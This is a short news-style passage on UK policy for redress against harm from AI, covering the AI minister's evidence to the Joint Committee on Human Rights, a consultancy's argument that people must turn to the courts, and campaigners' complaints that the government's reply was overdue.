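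The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the existing routes to redress before the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February. He pointed to claims in contract and tort, the data regulator's complaints process, and separate arrangements for online safety and employment. Asked whether these could cope with harm on a massive scale, he acknowledged that capacity was "an ongoing area of concern". In written evidence to the inquiry, the consultancy Handley Gill argued that because the government is pressing regulators to promote growth, people can't expect them to act and must go to court instead, if they have the knowledge and money.

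Narayan's list is accurate, but most of the routes on it end in litigation. In September, Narayan (2026) wrote to the Commons business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The government's reply to the human rights committee was due on 14 November. Ten campaigners and researchers complained in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) that the date had passed without a reply, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also records no commitments from the government.
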